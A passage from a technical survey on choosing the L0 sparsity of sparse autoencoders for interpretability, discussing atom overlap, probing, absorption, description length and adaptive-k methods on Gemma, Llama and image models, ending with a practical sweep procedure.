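| Monday | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The three cosines are 0.29 (legal text and Monday), −0.20 (legal text and Korean) and −0.06 (Monday and Korean). Their absolute values average 0.18, compared with 0 for pure atoms. Without the absolute values, the average would be 0.01, because the positive and negative cosines would nearly cancel.

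Only the change in c as L0 varies is informative, because even a correct dictionary can have a high overlap. The correct dictionary for the two-neuron layer, with three atoms 120 degrees apart, has an overlap of 0.5, while random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average overlap of about 0.017.

Weak mixing is also hard to detect. If two otherwise unrelated atoms of length 1 each contain a share γ of the same concept, the mixing adds only γ² to their cosine. In 2,304 dimensions, c would rise by about a tenth if every atom contained a 0.1 share of one concept, and would more than double if the share were 0.2.

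Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing one concept into several otherwise pure atoms at right angles raises c. They have only experimental evidence that c is lowest at the true L0. On their synthetic data with 50 concepts, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five random seeds. The minimum stayed close to 11 when they represented the concepts in 40 dimensions, which made the concepts' directions overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, where the latents were also purest.

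Other faults, such as absorption, can also raise c. Under full absorption, the "Monday" atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "day of the week" atom. Absorption tends to be worse at low L0, so it may cause some of the jump in a real model.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

In their main test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They trained three SAEs with different seeds at each L0 and evaluated them on more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

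For Llama, c had a clear minimum. For Gemma, c rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat range. In both models, the curve bent near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing also worked best.

A second test compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens. The overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Well above these values, JumpReLU's overlap rose much less than BatchTopK's and its probing results were much better, probably because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for all of them.

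A single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others. To check for this, the researchers projected activations onto the atoms of BatchTopK SAEs and plotted how often each value occurred. Pure atoms should give a narrow peak around zero, because most concepts are absent from most inputs. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second hump appeared at large values. The researchers suspect that some latents had become purer at 750 while others had begun to mix concepts.

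The agreement between overlap and probing is encouraging because only probing uses labels. But the layer 12 probes used 16 latents, and probes of that size barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones in Chanin's audit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, than at finding the exact optimum. They also found that c agrees less well with probing results at high L0, and they recommend using it with other tests. They think c is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

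"Sparse but Wrong" concludes that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, because many of those listed on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. Its sweep of L0 values supports this for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For other models, the conclusion is an extrapolation from a few layers of two small language models, and narrower SAEs should have a lower L0 anyway.

### The opposite trend in image models

Experiments on image models seem to favour much sparser codes. Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents at three values of k. Here are the mean Monosemanticity Scores and class purities on ImageNet, without their added penalties:

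| Image model | Score, k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Purity, k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.560 | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| ViT | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.155 | 24% | 13% | 6.5% |

Filus and Pokuciński also found that TopK SAEs with k = 10 had much higher coherence, measured by the overlap between active latents, than those with k = 32 or 64. BatchTopK SAEs had lower scores, which varied less with k.

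One explanation is that these scores tend to be higher for latents that fire on few images. Arithmetic supports this for class purity. The ImageNet validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. With 8,192 latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on 195 of the 50,000 images, so at most 50/195 = 26% of them can belong to one class. At k = 64 the limit is 13%, and at k = 128 it is 6.4%. The ViT's purities are almost exactly at these limits, so their fall as k rises is not evidence that its latents mix more concepts. Even a latent that fired on every dog and nothing else would have a purity under 1%, because ImageNet divides dogs into about 120 breeds.

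The coherence score has a similar bias. If two images each have k latents on their lists and share only the one being tested, their overlap is 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.053 for k = 10 and 0.008 for k = 64. That difference is large compared with the average of 0.084 that Filus and Pokuciński report for one of their SAEs. The Monosemanticity Score has no such formula, but it probably also falls when a latent covers a broader concept, since images of dogs resemble one another less than images of one breed do.

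The models and data also differ. The image SAEs factor one vector for a whole image, while the language SAEs factor one vector per token, taken partway through the network. The vector for a whole image may contain fewer concepts, in which case the best L0 really would be lower. We can't tell from these experiments, because neither image study tested k above 128, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested no image models.

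For CLIP at least, k = 10 also looks too low because the codes lose much of the information about what an image shows, even though their latents are the most coherent. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on the codes to recognise 100 kinds of object. It was right for 56–72% of images at k = 10 and 87–88% at k = 64, compared with 90% using CLIP's own vectors. For DINOv3, accuracy differed little, at about 90–91% for k = 10 and 92% for k = 64.

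The bias in the scores is the best-supported explanation, though it may not account for the whole trend. A fairer comparison would widen the SAE in proportion to k, for example from 8,192 latents at k = 32 to 32,768 at k = 128, so that the average latent fires equally often. Measuring atom overlap in the same SAEs would show whether image models have a bend, and where.

### Choosing by description length

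Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits. For each active latent, one has to record which latent it is and how strongly it fires. With D latents and B bits per coefficient, this takes at most about

**L0 × (B + log₂ D)**

bits per input. Lowering L0 shortens the description, but keeping the same error then usually requires more latents, which raises log₂ D.

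For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per coefficient, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Recording all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. That figure comes from multiplying the two bracketed terms in the formula, which should be added. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE's advantage over this dictionary is much smaller than the paper's figure suggests. The SAE is also the only one of the three that loses information.

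The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. This is reasonable if the dictionary is small compared with the data, but not if it stores the data. For a dictionary with one atom for each of a billion recorded activations, the formula gives only about 37 bits per input. Describing the atoms would take another 5,376 bits per input, so an analyst comparing very wide SAEs has to count those bits too.

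The full procedure has five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and L0s that all have about this error.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the error allows.
4. Calculate how many bits each latent needs from how often each of its rounded values occurs, and add these up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned almost whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. The result is appealing, but it rests on inspecting sample latents from a simple dataset.

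Minimising description length can rule out some codes that minimising L0 would select. Suppose two independent concepts are each present in 20% of inputs, and count only the bits needed to record which latents fire. Two pure latents have an L0 of 0.40 and need 1.44 bits per input. Adding a third latent for inputs with both concepts, so that at most one latent fires on any input, lowers L0 to 0.36 but raises the description length to 1.51 bits.

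Choosing the shortest description doesn't prevent absorption, however. In the earlier example with "day of the week" and "Monday", separate latents take 1.35 bits and absorption takes 1.19, so the shorter description is the wrong one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which records whether "Monday" is present only if "day of the week" is. That takes 1.16 bits and keeps the general latent active, but an ordinary SAE doesn't use such a code.

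Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out a practical problem. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error, so the SAEs no longer meet the condition in step 2. Researchers can therefore use the method to choose a combination of width and L0, but not to choose L0 for a given width.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

Another approach is to choose the number of active latents, k, separately for each input. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts k from each activation vector. For most of training, it uses a smooth version of TopK so that the reconstruction error can adjust this prediction. For the last steps, it freezes the predictor and switches to ordinary TopK, because the model could otherwise encode information in latents with tiny weights.

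Without a limit, the predictor would activate as many latents as it could. A penalty therefore keeps the average k near a target, and no input can have more than twice that many active latents. SoftSAE distributes the active latents among inputs, but the analyst still has to choose the target average.

On CLIP, the predicted k was low for images of a single object against a plain background and high for images with text or several objects. But k doesn't depend only on the number of concepts. Covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered k less than blurring that part or filling it in naturally, apparently because the predictor treated the rectangle's sharp edges as content.

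Stępień and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These are their absorption scores, where lower is better:

| Target L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |

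At an L0 of 40 or more, SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK, but L0 mattered more than the choice among these designs. Raising BatchTopK's L0 from 20 to 160 cut its absorption by four fifths, while switching from BatchTopK to SoftSAE at an L0 of 20 hardly reduced it. Every design did best at 160 or 320. This fits the bend near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for the same layer, although the SAEs here were half as wide and trained on different text.

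SoftSAE's other results were mixed. One test measured whether switching off ten latents removes one concept without disturbing others. SoftSAE had the best score at a target of 320 (0.250, against 0.178 for Matryoshka) but the worst at 80. Training took about 6 hours instead of 2.5, and the smooth selection becomes a bottleneck for very wide SAEs.

Lee and colleagues try to avoid setting a target sparsity. If atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, the code and the activation vector have the same length. Their method therefore adds latents from the strongest down until the two lengths match as closely as possible. With readings of 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.3 and an activation of length 2.24, it keeps the first two, since √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24.

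When atoms overlap, the correct code and its activation can have different lengths. With the atoms 120 degrees apart, for example, the correct code (1, 1, 0) has length 1.41, but its activation has length 1. The paper's limit on this mismatch is too loose to be useful for 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, even if the atoms are as far apart as possible.

In practice, the weight of an added loss term takes the place of k. On layer 6 of GPT-2, a weight of 1/32 gave an average of 2,037 active latents, 1/64 gave 1,110, and 1/128 gave 315. The 1/32 setting reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK with 1,024 latents, but the 1/128 setting had an error of 0.132, five times that of TopK with only 256. Since 2,037 active latents are hardly a simpler description of 768 coordinates, the method doesn't yet offer a way to choose a useful L0.

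### A procedure for a new model

No single measure is reliable enough to choose L0, but several together can narrow it down:

1. *Fix the layer, the data and the number of latents.* The best L0 depends on all three, so a change in any of them calls for a new sweep.
2. *Choose a wide range.* For a language model of a few billion parameters and an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 is a sensible start. For image vectors, begin at about 10. These ranges are inferences from the few models above. Stay well below the number of coordinates in the activation vector.
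3. *Train one SAE at each level, with two or three seeds if possible.* BatchTopK makes this easy because it sets the average L0 directly. Begin each run with a higher L0 and lower it gradually, since an SAE that starts too low may not recover.
4. *Check for dead latents.* *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs with a low k take much longer to get rid of them, especially if they are wide. Train these for longer, and leave dead latents out of the overlap, because their atoms may never have learned anything.
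5. *Plot atom overlap against L0 and find the bend.* With 32,768 latents, the full matrix of cosines takes up 4.3 GB at four bytes per number. With 131,072 it takes 69 GB, so compute it in blocks.
6. *Run sparse probing with one latent and with a few,* on as many labelled concepts as possible. For language models, measure absorption as well.
7. *Train more SAEs around the bend* and read examples from the whole activation range of some randomly chosen latents.
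8. *Choose the lowest L0 on the flat part of the overlap curve that also does well on the other tests.* If they disagree, choose the higher value, because too low an L0 damages nearly every latent, while too high an L0 leaves many intact. JumpReLU is a good choice if the range remains wide, since it tolerates a high L0 better.

These are the main signs of a wrong level:

| Check | L0 too low | L0 too high |
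|---|---|---|
| Atom overlap | Jumps | Rises slowly, and less for JumpReLU |
| Projections onto atoms | Wide peak around zero | A second hump of large values, then a wide peak |
| Sparse probing | Gets worse | Gets worse, but less for JumpReLU |
| Absorption | Common | Usually rarer |
| Latents that suffer most | Those for common concepts | Those for rare concepts |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to replace the sweep with a method that adjusts L0 during training to minimise atom overlap. It worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Above the right L0, the overlap barely changes with L0, and it responds only many steps after L0 changes, so the method easily sets L0 too low.

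For SNMF, where the analyst limits the number of neurons in each atom, the sweep needs a measure other than the overlap between atoms. Atoms with fewer neurons share fewer of them by chance, so overlap tends to fall as the limit gets stricter, even if the concepts are no better separated. It would be better to test each limit on detection and steering, as in the comparison of 1%, 5% and 10%, and to add unrestricted atoms as a baseline.
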